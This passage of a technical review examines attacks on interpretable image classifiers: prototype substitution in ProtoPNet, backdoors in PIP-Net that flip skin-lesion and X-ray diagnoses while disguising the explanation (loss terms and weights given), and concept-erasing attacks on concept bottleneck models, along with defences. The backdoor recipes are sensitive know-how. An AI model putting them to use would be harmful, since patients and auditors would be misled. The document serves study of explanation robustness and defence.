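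Only the version with unseen birds could deceive a reader, because it shows a beak next to a beak or a wing next to a wing. A reader would have to know birds to notice that the stored patch belongs to a species the network was never trained on. A developer could use the same method to make a model's explanations look better. If the prototypes of a skin cancer classifier showed rulers that doctors had placed beside the lesions, the developer could look for ruler-free patches with similar representations and show those instead. Baniecki and Biecek did not try this or test whether people notice the unseen birds.

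An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the training photographs could catch both versions fairly easily. If the projection was done honestly, every prototype is the representation of some patch in the training set, so the auditor could encode the photographs and check that each prototype has an exact match. This check would only confirm where the pictures came from, not which of their features the network responds to.

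### Can a 1 look like a 0?

If prototypes are mainly landmarks, even arbitrary ones might work. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, tested something close to this on handwritten digits. Their networks extend the design of PrototypeDL. They use a decoder, a network that turns internal numbers back into an image, to draw each prototype, and have no projection step.

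They first trained a network with four layers of prototypes, which classified 98.05% of test digits correctly. The prototypes in the first layer looked like clear digits, but those in the third and fourth looked almost alike. They then copied the last layer's prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them, and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about the same, even when they replaced the copied prototypes with random numbers. With the random numbers, the decoder still drew sharp digits.

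This is slightly less bad than it sounds. The encoder could adapt, and the training objective pulled the representations of real digits towards the prototypes, so the encoder could learn to put 3s near a random list of numbers, which would then stand for a 3. But the prototype's own numbers contributed little to its meaning, and a clear picture wasn't evidence that the network had learned something about digits.

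The "0" in the paper's subtitle comes from a simpler task, telling zeros from all other digits, on which the single-layer network reached 99.83% accuracy. The decoder rendered one of the network's four prototypes as a perfect 0, and the twelve test images closest to that prototype were all zeros. Yet the output layer assigned 66% of this prototype's contribution to "other digits", whereas a reader who saw only the picture would assume that resembling it counts towards a 0. The network still classified those twelve zeros correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one.

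The experiments by García-Cuesta and colleagues show only inadvertent manipulation of prototypes, though they write that it can also be deliberate. The mismatch arose in ordinary training, with no attacker. It is also mild, since a vote of 66% comes from a modest difference between two weights. When several prototypes carry overlapping information, an output layer can give one of them an odd weight and compensate with the others. Baniecki and Biecek found contradictory weights on redundant prototypes in their car network too. The obvious remedy is to display each prototype's weight next to its picture, which is manageable with four prototypes but much less so with 2,000.

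### Are prototype networks interpretable?

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept that prototypes are useful pictures for examining a network after it has made a prediction, as one might examine any black box. But they reject the idea that the architecture justifies extra trust in high-stakes decisions. In their view, whether a prototype network looks interpretable depends on the particular network, much as a linear model becomes unreadable when it has too many coefficients.

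Rudin's group does not seem to have replied directly. The closest thing to a reply is in the appendix of *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, co-written by Alina Barnett, one of the designers of ProtoPNet. The appendix cites the car experiment as work on manipulating prototypes directly and notes that this requires access to the model's parameters, but it does not dispute the result. The point about access is correct and would reassure a hospital that trusts its supplier, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to check the supplier, because the supplier has that access.

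Other prototype researchers concede much of the criticism but continue to work on the models. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of open problems, accepts that similarity between internal representations does not guarantee fidelity, and that nobody can tell from a score whether colour or shape produced the match. It considers having a vision-language model describe the match in words as a remedy, but notes that this description would itself be a post-hoc explanation and might be unfaithful. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier networks effectively base their matches on the whole image, although they display only one part.

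*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still describes prototype networks' reasoning as transparent, but it reports that prototypes tend to cluster on the most telling region of an object. It says this "fatally undermines" explanations that are supposed to combine several parts, and proposes reorganising the representation space. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) objects that part-prototypes exist only as internal numbers, with no image of their own, and proposes a design that ties named concepts to visible evidence.

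Rudin's group had tried a different improvement before the car experiment. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a prototype is a ball in the space of representations instead of a single point, and the display shows several training patches from inside it. Someone who sees five patches that share a colour but not a shape has a better chance of guessing what the network responds to. This helps when the ambiguity is unintentional, but it would do less against deliberate substitution, since a developer could look for several substitute patches as easily as one.

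I think the verdict is right about guarantees but otherwise too sweeping. The experiment covers one architecture and, for the cars, one pair of data sets, and Baniecki and Biecek leave other pairs to future work. Prototype networks also differ a lot in quality. Huang and colleagues made prototypes mark the same body part far more consistently, which would make little sense if all such networks were equally uninterpretable. But a buyer cannot infer a model's quality from the fact that it uses prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) found that even with a formal approach, explanations sufficient to guarantee an answer can need thousands of components.

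### What people make of the explanations

The main evidence Baniecki and Biecek cite for visual confirmation bias is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat-map methods: GradCAM, which is post-hoc, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with the model's prediction and explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

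| Method | Correct predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues summarise this by saying that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which is about the average of the four methods. ProtoPNet had the lowest figure, 53.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It also had the largest gap between correct and wrong predictions, about 20 points, compared with 5 for GradCAM. So the study shows that people believe many wrong predictions that come with prototypes, but it gives no reason to think prototypes are worse in this respect than heat maps. No group judged predictions without explanations, so we can't say how much of the belief the explanations caused.

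A second task avoids some of the bias by asking participants to pick the correct prediction for a photograph from four options, each shown with its explanation. When the model itself was right, they picked correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, which produces post-hoc heat maps, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time, so its explanations were more useful for this task than those of either self-explaining prototype model.

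Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, the ratings barely correlated with the model's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value would mean agreement, but neither was statistically significant. I put more weight on the ProtoTree result because the ProtoPNet p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten data points, which could easily have missed moderate agreement.

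*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that these ratings vary widely from person to person. It also says that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, so participants don't follow the model's process. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because their pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree's real explanations can involve ten decisions, and participants made only the last two. The simplification makes the study a weaker test of the full explanations, but the pilot participants' reaction suggests that ordinary users would struggle with them.

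Two newer studies tested prototypes in other ways. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people to rate how consistent a model's prototypes looked, and they rated DisParQ's prototypes clearly higher than PIP-Net's. Such ratings measure plausibility. The study also gave participants a more demanding task, which was to predict which region of an image the model would match to a prototype.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototypes for an agent that drives in a racing game, with two groups of 25 people. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, although people did not report more confidence overall. This is some of the better evidence for prototypes, because people had to predict behaviour, not just approve of a picture. But none of these studies showed participants a deliberately altered set of prototypes, so it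 is still unknown how often a careful reader would notice a substitution.

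## PIP-Net: hiding a backdoor in medical image explanations

In the cases so far, the explanation changed while the answer stayed the same. With a backdoor, a small pattern in the corner of a medical image can flip the diagnosis while the explanation looks much as it did before or even supports the wrong diagnosis. Baniecki and Biecek planted such backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that has no projection step, so their car substitution doesn't work on it. In the most successful version, the pattern flipped 97.3% of skin lesion diagnoses, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 87.6%.

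### How PIP-Net reaches an answer

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) tried to make a network in which the patches it matches also look alike to people. ProtoPNet stores its prototypes as lists of numbers, whereas PIP-Net uses the encoder's output channels as prototypes. With the ConvNeXt encoder, there are 768 of them.

1. The encoder turns the image into a grid, 26 by 26 with ConvNeXt, with one number per prototype at each position.
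2. A softmax function converts the numbers at each position into shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the position.
3. For each prototype k, the network keeps the largest share found anywhere in the grid. This is the presence score pₖ, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. The score for a class c is Σₖ w_ck pₖ, where no weight w_ck may be negative.

Prototypes can therefore add evidence for a class but never subtract it, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes when describing its use of PIP-Net on chest X-rays. In the last step, the developer illustrates each prototype by searching a set of images for the patches where the prototype's share is highest.

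Two terms in the training objective give the prototypes their meaning. The alignment loss uses two altered versions of the same photograph, such as a rotated one and a recoloured one, and compares the shares z′ and z″ at matching positions:

L_A = −average of log(z′ · z″)

This term is zero only if both versions assign each position entirely to the same prototype. A network could get to zero by using one prototype for everything, so a second term, the uniformity loss, penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images. Neither term needs labels, so PIP-Net can learn its prototypes before it learns to classify.

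The approach works well on ordinary photographs. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the ten best patches for each bird prototype showed the same body part. On average, 92% of the patches did with ConvNeXt and 63% with the older ResNet-50 encoder, compared with 44% for ProtoPNet. By this measure, the backdoor experiments attacked one of the better prototype networks.

### Training the backdoor

The attacker starts with a normally trained PIP-Net and makes a copy to alter. For every training image, they create a second version with the trigger added and the label swapped, so that a benign lesion with the trigger counts as malignant and vice versa. They then train the copy to reduce

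L = λ₁ C + λ₂ A_clean + λ₃ A_trigger + λ₄ U_clean + λ₅ U_trigger

C is the ordinary classification loss. It rewards right answers on clean images and wrong answers on triggered ones.

A_clean is the alignment loss between the copy's and the original network's representations of the same clean image. It keeps the explanations of clean images roughly unchanged.

A_trigger compares the copy's representation of the triggered image with the original network's representation of the clean image. When this term is small, the explanation looks as if the trigger weren't there.

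The two U terms are uniformity losses, which keep the network using its full range of prototypes on both kinds of image.

The weight λ₃ separates the two attacks. The disguising attack sets it to 4, which keeps the explanation of a triggered image close to the original one. Setting it to 0 in the red herring attack removes that constraint, so the network can display strong but false evidence for the wrong answer. Baniecki and Biecek describe a range of results between the two, but they also changed the other weights, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of λ₃.

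| Attack | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | λ₄ | λ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Red herring | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The disguising attack must change the presence scores, since identical scores would give an identical answer. The attacker can only make the change small or plausible. Max-pooling probably helps the attacker. The alignment loss covers all 676 positions in the grid, so a change at a few of them may increase the loss only slightly. But a high value at a single position is enough to give a prototype a high presence score, which can determine the answer if the prototype's weight is large enough.

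The names of the attacks come from earlier work on post-hoc explanations. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained networks in which a trigger changed both the prediction and the heat map that a separate explanation method produced. They point out that the best attack depends on the task. Full disguise makes little sense for a malware detector, because an explanation that still listed malicious features would contradict the verdict "harmless". A red herring that highlights harmless features is more useful to the attacker.

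Their attack altered the explanation only for the class the network predicted. Baniecki and Biecek argue that this isn't enough for PIP-Net, which can show its evidence for every class. Suppose a trigger changes the prediction from "malignant" to "benign". The evidence for "benign" may look normal, but a doctor can also ask why the network did not answer "malignant", and the evidence for that class might reveal the trigger. All the class explanations come from the same grid of shares, so aligning the whole grid covers every class.

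PIP-Net is easier to attack than a post-hoc method in one respect, because its explanation is an intermediate result that ordinary training can adjust directly. Its alignment loss can also serve as most of the attacker's objective. Many post-hoc heat maps, by contrast, measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, so training a network to produce a particular heat map requires second derivatives. These are zero for the most common activation function, so Noppel and colleagues had to replace it with a smooth approximation during training.

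The attacker has to control the training run, because someone who could only insert altered images into the training data could not add terms to the objective. A contractor who trains a network for a hospital would have that control.

### How well the attacks worked

Baniecki and Biecek used two public collections of medical images, ISIC 2019 and MURA. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions for training and 8,238 for testing. They treated ordinary moles as benign and everything else as malignant, including an "unknown" category that appears only in the test set. This made about 70% of the test images malignant, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by always answering "malignant". MURA has about 40,000 bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal.

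The experiments used PIP-Nets trained with three encoders. Each image received one of four different triggers in a randomly chosen corner, which is harder for the attacker than one fixed pattern in one place. Everything was run three times, and the weights were not tuned. The success rate in the table is the share of triggered images whose prediction changed.

| Images | Encoder | Accuracy, disguising | Success, disguising | Accuracy, red herring | Success, red herring |
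|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| ISIC | ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| ISIC | ConvNeXt | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| MURA | ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
| MURA | ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| MURA | ConvNeXt | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

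ConvNeXt was the easiest encoder to attack, although it was also the most accurate and gave PIP-Net its best bird prototypes. The red herring attack flipped more answers than the disguising attack in all six settings, as expected, since it lets the explanation change. Some of the ResNets lost around five percentage points of accuracy. A hospital could notice this if it had the original network for comparison, but a hospital with only the altered one might conclude that the task was hard.

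Because the success rate doesn't measure whether the explanation hid anything, Baniecki and Biecek also report the misalignment between the altered network's representations and the original's. Under the disguising attack, this misalignment was on average 1.3 times as high for triggered images as for clean ones, compared with 26 times under the red herring attack. The red herring ratios ranged from about 4.5 for ResNet-18 to 88 for ConvNeXt, both on MURA X-rays.

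As a side effect, the red herring also changed the representations of *clean* images. In every setting, it moved them further from the originals than the disguising attack moved those of triggered images. An auditor who had kept the original network could therefore detect the change without knowing the trigger.

In one published example, an X-ray changes from "abnormal" to "normal" and no box marks the trigger. In another, the explanation gains a single new prototype, which looks plausible and accounts for most of the change. A red herring example shows several convincing pieces of evidence for the wrong answer. Because boxes simplify the underlying similarity maps, Baniecki and Biecek also looked at the maps. Under the disguising attack, these too were similar with and without the trigger.

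The attack failed on some images because the prediction did not change, the network highlighted the trigger as a reason for its answer, or both. Baniecki and Biecek saw such failures only for one particular corner or one particular trigger out of four. A complete failure in one corner would lower the success rate to about 75%, close to the lowest figure in the table. They don't count how often the trigger appeared in the explanation, so a success rate of 91% doesn't mean that 91% of triggered images had an innocent explanation. The experiment shows that a network can hide a trigger this way, and the misalignment figures suggest that the explanation usually changes little, but we don't know how often a doctor would notice something odd.

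### Why inspecting every prototype doesn't help

Nauta and colleagues say that PIP-Net's prototypes show "the entire reasoning of the model". This suggests auditing the network by looking at all of its prototypes before using it. That is feasible, since the backdoored skin lesion network used only 70.

The audit works for shortcuts that occur in the available images. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) used a version of the skin lesion data in which about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained coloured stickers. They found 43 prototypes that responded to the stickers. Accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 67.0% to 9.1% when stickers were pasted into the images. Setting the weights of the sticker prototypes to zero brought it back to 65.7%, and reduced overall accuracy on the normal test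 set only from 94.1% to 93.5%.

A planted trigger is different because it doesn't appear in the images used to illustrate the prototypes. Suppose a prototype responds both to a certain skin texture and to the trigger. Its ten best patches will all show skin texture, because the auditor's collection contains no triggers. The patches are accurate examples of what activates the prototype, but only among the images in that collection. Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that the trigger may have no prototype of its own, so the network matches it to an existing one. The softmax makes this plausible, since the prototypes' shares at each position must add up to 1 whatever the image shows there.

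If an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every class score stays near zero and PIP-Net can abstain, which should help with unfamiliar inputs. Nauta and colleagues tested this with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. A network trained on cats and dogs accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce such results with their medical networks, which accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or bone X-rays. Even with more favourable thresholds, the networks never abstained as intended. The comparison is inexact because the earlier networks distinguished at least 37 classes and the medical ones only two. Abstention can partly work in medical networks. When Nauta and colleagues disabled the prototypes for one view of the hip, their network gave zero scores to roughly half of the X-rays taken from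 that view. But a network that accepts most birds as medical images can't be relied on to reject a small pattern in a corner. Even a network that abstained as intended might miss the pattern, since the rest of the image would still contain familiar features.

### Possible defences

Baniecki and Biecek did not test any defences against their attack. They suggest one candidate, a method for correcting prototypes by hand, and research on ordinary backdoors offers others.

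With a naive backdoor, one of PIP-Net's prototypes highlights the trigger, so a careful reader can find it. The disguising attack removes this clue. Noppel and colleagues had already shown that full disguise can defeat automatic detectors that rely on post-hoc explanations.

Other detectors ignore the explanation and try to reconstruct the trigger from the network. One of these, Neural Cleanse, also infers which class the trigger leads to. Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) report in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* that this inference is reliable even when the reconstructed trigger isn't quite right. But the PIP-Net backdoor has no single target class, because it flips answers in both directions, and it uses four patterns. A cruder test, covering each corner of an image in turn to see whether the diagnosis changes, might do better. It would stop working if an attacker chose a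 less obvious trigger, such as a slight rotation or a change in colour temperature, both of which Baniecki and Biecek list as worth exploring.

For human correction, they suggest ProtoPDebug, from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022). A user looks at each prototype of a ProtoPNet alongside the training images that activate it most, and marks the bad prototypes. Further training then penalises any prototype that responds to the marked patches, which also keeps the network from relearning them. The user can also mark good prototypes for the network to keep.

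In one test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three bird species. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean images. A rival method did worse, even with annotations for every image. On a harder task, recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays from new sources, the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

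The method depends on the user seeing the problem. Bontempelli and colleagues assume that misleading features appear as visible prototypes, as the coloured squares did because they were in the training images. A user who has only clean images would find nothing to mark in a backdoored PIP-Net. A user with a triggered image could mark the prototype it activated, but the network might also use that prototype for legitimate predictions. It can also be hard to tell which prototypes are suspicious. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds an interactive version of PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypes with no clear meaning. Bontempelli and colleagues also warn that a malicious annotator could use human correction to corrupt the network.

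Backdoor removal doesn't require anyone to see the trigger. In the defence by Adithya A and colleagues, a "prototype" is an average of the network's internal activations for one class, not a picture that the network displays. The defender computes these averages from clean images amounting to about 5% of the training data, then briefly retrains the network, penalising movement from an image's true class towards the attacker's target class.

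The researchers tested it on ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 88.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.7%. It did less well on a 200-class dataset, where 18.4% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell from 57.1% to 48.5%. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) applies a related idea to photographs and spoken commands.

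Two results are encouraging for PIP-Net. One version of the defence, which needs no target class, did well against attacks that shift every class to the next one. With two classes, such a shift is the same as the flip in the medical experiments. The defence also worked against an attack that gives triggered images internal representations like those of clean ones, cutting its success rate from 98.1% to 0.3%. The disguising attack does something similar, though it aligns the representation at every position in the grid, not just overall. Even if the defence removed the backdoor from a PIP-Net, the retraining would change the encoder, so someone would have to recheck what each prototype responds to.

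## Concept bottlenecks: false concepts with an unchanged prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) names each feature it uses, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", so people don't have to guess which feature the model responds to, as they do with a prototype. But the model can still score a named concept incorrectly. An attacker can slightly alter an X-ray so that a CBM reports a large bone spur that isn't there, without changing the severity grade.

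### How a concept bottleneck learns

Koh and colleagues trained both the encoder, which scores the concepts, and the output layer on images that people had labelled with the concepts and the right answer.

In joint training, the developer trains both parts at once to reduce

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

When λ is small, the encoder can distort the concepts to get more answers right. In sequential training, the encoder first learns the concepts without using the answer, and the developer then trains the output layer on the encoder's scores. Hybrid training, a later compromise, trains the encoder only on the concepts for the first half of training, then trains both parts together at a lower learning rate. Koh and colleagues also tried a version in which the output layer learns from the true concept labels instead of the encoder's scores.

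The choice between joint and sequential training affects accuracy on some tasks. Koh and colleagues' joint model got the species wrong in 19.9% of bird photographs and their sequential model in 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the joint and sequential models did equally well.

The two data sets also label concepts differently. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concepts. By contrast, two knees with the same severity grade can have different concepts.

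### Different concepts, same answer

Suppose a model has three concepts, a, b and c, and answers "yes" when 2a + b + c − 1.5 is positive. An image that contains a and b has the concept scores (1, 1, 0), which give a total of 1.5. If an attacker changes the scores to (1, 0, 1), the total is still 1.5. The reader sees c in place of b, but the answer and the model's confidence stay the same. An attacker who only needs to preserve the answer could also change the scores to (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 0). Both give 0.5 and therefore "yes", although they disagree about every concept.

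The displayed concept scores misdescribe the image, but they are still the scores the model uses to compute its answer, so an auditor who recomputed the answer from them would find nothing wrong.

Such an attack also undermines the corrections that CBMs let experts make. Suppose an image contains b and c, but an attacker has made the model report only a. A doctor notices that a is false and sets it to 0. The total falls from 0.5 to −1.5, so the correction makes a correct prediction wrong. To avoid this, the doctor would also have to restore b and c.

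An attacker has more ways to change the concept scores without changing the prediction in real models than in this example, because the X-ray model combines ten concept scores into one number and the bird model uses 112 scores to choose one species.

### Erasing, introducing and confounding concepts

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, designed three attacks of this kind. All of them look for a small change δ to the image that keeps the answer the same. They differ in what they maximise, where a concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5:

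- Erasure maximises the number of targeted concepts that go from present to absent.
- Introduction maximises the number that go from absent to present.
- Confounding maximises the sum of the two.

A count like this has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a score crosses 0.5. The attacks therefore use the scores instead. At each step, they adjust the pixels to increase a weighted sum of two terms, one for keeping the original prediction and one for moving the concept scores in the desired direction.

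Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on three data sets. C-MNIST consists of handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten of these name the digit ("is a 4"), and the other two record whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. CUB consists of bird images with 112 concepts, and OAI consists of knee X-rays with ten. They drew 500 test images from each data set and skipped any where the model got the answer or too many of the concepts wrong.

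In the table, erasure is the share of targeted concepts that the attack removed. Introduction is the number of new concepts as a percentage of the original number, so it can exceed 100%. Similarity, measured after a confounding attack, is the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts on both the old and new lists divided by the number on either. The last two rows show results for robust concept learning, a defence.

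| Model | Erasure, digits | Erasure, birds | Erasure, X-rays | Introduction, digits | Introduction, birds | Similarity, digits | Similarity, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary attack | 4% | 1% | 0% | 53% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
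| Robust, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Robust, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

A similarity of 0.20 means that if the lists before and after the attack each had 30 concepts, they would share only ten. The introduction attack is harder to notice because it adds false concepts and leaves most of the true ones in place. On birds, the joint model kept 92% of its original concepts and gained 33% more.

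The ordinary attack in the first row is the same procedure without the concept term. Its low erasure rates show that noise doesn't usually remove concepts as a side effect. But the erasure attacks ran for at most 1,000 steps, while the others ran for up to 5,000. In the longer introduction runs, the ordinary attack also removed 23% of the bird concepts, although it didn't target them.

Some of the digit explanations contradict the model's prediction. Each digit has a concept that names it and at most two line concepts, and many digits have only one line concept. With an erasure rate of 67%, the attack must have removed some of the naming concepts too. The model might then predict "4" while its concepts indicate that the image does not show a 4.

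The X-ray results matter more in practice. In the published example, the attack makes the score for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone very high without changing the severity grade. Sinha and colleagues warn that a doctor might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem that does not exist. Because the X-ray concepts are graded, they counted a concept as erased only if its score moved by more than 2.

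Erasure worked best against joint models on all three data sets. Sinha and colleagues expected this, because joint training lets concepts pick up spurious correlations with the answer. But the confounding attack on X-rays moved the concept scores more in the sequential model (1.06 on average) than in the joint one (0.57), so sequential training isn't a reliable protection.

It is hard to say how visible the changes were. The budget for birds was 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack's formula requires, this is over six times the budget used to move ProtoPNet's matches from a bird's head to its stomach. The budgets for digits and X-rays were 30 and 10, which can't be on that scale. Sinha and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but accept that larger budgets produce visible ones.

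Sinha and colleagues' joint model also seems to have predicted bird concepts less accurately than Koh and colleagues' original, getting 13% wrong on clean photographs compared with 3%. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept error a weight of 0.001, whereas Koh and colleagues report 0.01. A model that has learned its concepts less well may be easier to attack, so the bird results may not carry over to a better-trained CBM.

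For birds, a simple check would catch many of these attacks. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so software can compare the displayed concepts with the standard list for the predicted species. For example, it would flag a prediction of a black-winged species if the displayed concepts didn't include black wings. The check doesn't work for knees, since their concepts vary from patient to patient.

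### How much the fixed answer limits the attacker

An attacker who has to preserve the answer cannot change the concepts arbitrarily. Peng, Ye and colleagues measured how much this requirement limits the attack in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025). They attacked classifiers that can recognise animals absent from their training data. Such a classifier predicts an image's concepts, like "stripes", and then picks the animal whose known list of concepts is closest to the predicted ones.

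On a data set of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, one of these classifiers, ReZSL, had an average squared concept error of 1.60 (in hundredths) for animals it had not seen in training. An attack that could change the answer raised the error to 4.41, but one that had to preserve the answer raised it only to 2.21, an increase nearly four-fifths smaller. Taking ten steps instead of five made almost no difference. The pattern was similar for two other classifiers and two other data sets.

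Peng and colleagues conclude that preserving the answer severely limits the attack. This is probably partly because these classifiers choose whichever known concept list is closest, so the predicted concepts have to stay fairly near the right list. The output layer of a CBM, by contrast, can learn weights that let concepts compensate for each other. The conclusion also depends on how error is measured. Peng and colleagues averaged it over all concepts, while the erasure attack of Sinha and colleagues targeted one concept at a time. A single false concept barely changes the average but could be enough to mislead a doctor.

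### Training the concepts to resist

Sinha and colleagues' defence, robust concept learning, applies adversarial training to the concepts. For each training image, the developer finds an altered version on which the encoder gets the concepts as wrong as possible, then trains the model to reduce the sum of the answer error, the concept error on the original image and the concept error on the altered one. (The published pseudocode uses the answer error for the altered image, which would be a different defence, but the text is clear.)

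Combined with hybrid training, this cut the erasure rate to 18% on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on X-rays. The effect on introduction is less certain for birds, because Sinha and colleagues report a rate of 23% in one table and 7% in another for the same budget. They also report rates of only 12% to 14% for larger budgets, although a larger budget should make the attack more successful.

The defence also made some results worse, although Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without it as similar. On birds, the hybrid model's accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, and its concept errors on clean photographs rose from 11% to 18%, or from about 12 to 20 mistakes per photograph across 112 concepts. Its explanations would therefore be worse even without an attack. On X-rays, the error in the severity grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45, but the concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53. The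 digit results hardly changed.

The X-ray result may overstate how well the defence works. Under the confounding attack, the average change in concept scores fell from 0.7 to 0.0019 in the hybrid model. Doubling the attack's budget left the erasure rate at 1%, while the rate for the undefended joint model rose from 62% to 74%. Adversarial training may have made the concepts that stable, but it sometimes only flattens the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack misses harmful changes that still exist. An attack that doesn't use gradients could distinguish these two possibilities. Sinha and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attacks, and nobody seems to have tried a stronger one on it since.

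### Same concepts, different answer

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, reversed the attack by changing the answer while keeping the displayed concepts the same. They ran the attack on an ordinary CBM, not on the "hybrid" models in the title, which are a new design that lets information bypass the concepts.

The attack treats a concept as unchanged if its score stays on the same side of 0.5, although the output layer receives the exact score. In the three-concept model above, the scores (1, 0, 0) give a total of 0.5, and (0.6, 0, 0) give −0.3. The prediction changes from "yes" to "no", but a display that rounds the scores would show only concept *a* as present in both cases.

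The attack uses projected gradient descent to push the image towards a wrong answer. If a concept's score is close to 0.5, the algorithm also finds the pixels whose changes would push the score across 0.5 and cancels or slightly reverses those changes. The attack fails if any concept still flips.

| Data set | Success, concept-preserving attack | Success, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
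| Shapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Shapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

An attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer without changing any concept, measured on test images that the model had classified correctly. The shapes are computer-drawn pairs, such as a triangle and a rectangle, and the concepts include stripes and thick outlines.

The high rate for birds partly reflects a poor model. About half of the bird photographs had 15 or more wrong concepts before any attack, which Opsahl and Antun compare to random guessing. The model must have been using its scores to carry information other than what the concepts' names mean, a form of leakage. For the shapes, the model had learned the concepts properly, and the special attack did only about four percentage points better than the ordinary one. This small difference also means that an ordinary attack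 on the answer often leaves the rounded concepts unchanged.

Displaying the exact scores would expose this attack to a reader who knew what the scores normally looked like. A developer could also round the scores before they reach the output layer, so that the same displayed concepts always gave the same answer. Opsahl and Antun tried rounding in a separate experiment, and the ordinary CBM's accuracy on birds fell substantially. Rounding wouldn't stop erasure or introduction, because those attacks push scores past the threshold.

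### Protecting the answer can expose the concepts

Most studies of attacks measure only whether the model's final answer changes. The evidence on whether CBMs are robust is mixed. One earlier study, which judged robustness by the final answer, found that bottlenecks make models more robust, while Sinha and colleagues, who looked at the concepts, found them fragile. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this disagreement.

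Zhang and colleagues used an image generator with a setting for each concept, so they could attack either the generator's overall input or the individual concepts. CBMs were more robust than ordinary networks to attacks on the overall input but less robust to attacks on the concepts. When the researchers made random changes instead, the CBM's answers on birds changed more often than the ordinary network's at every strength, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. The study used generated images and CBMs fitted to networks that were already trained, so it doesn't replace tests on real photographs.

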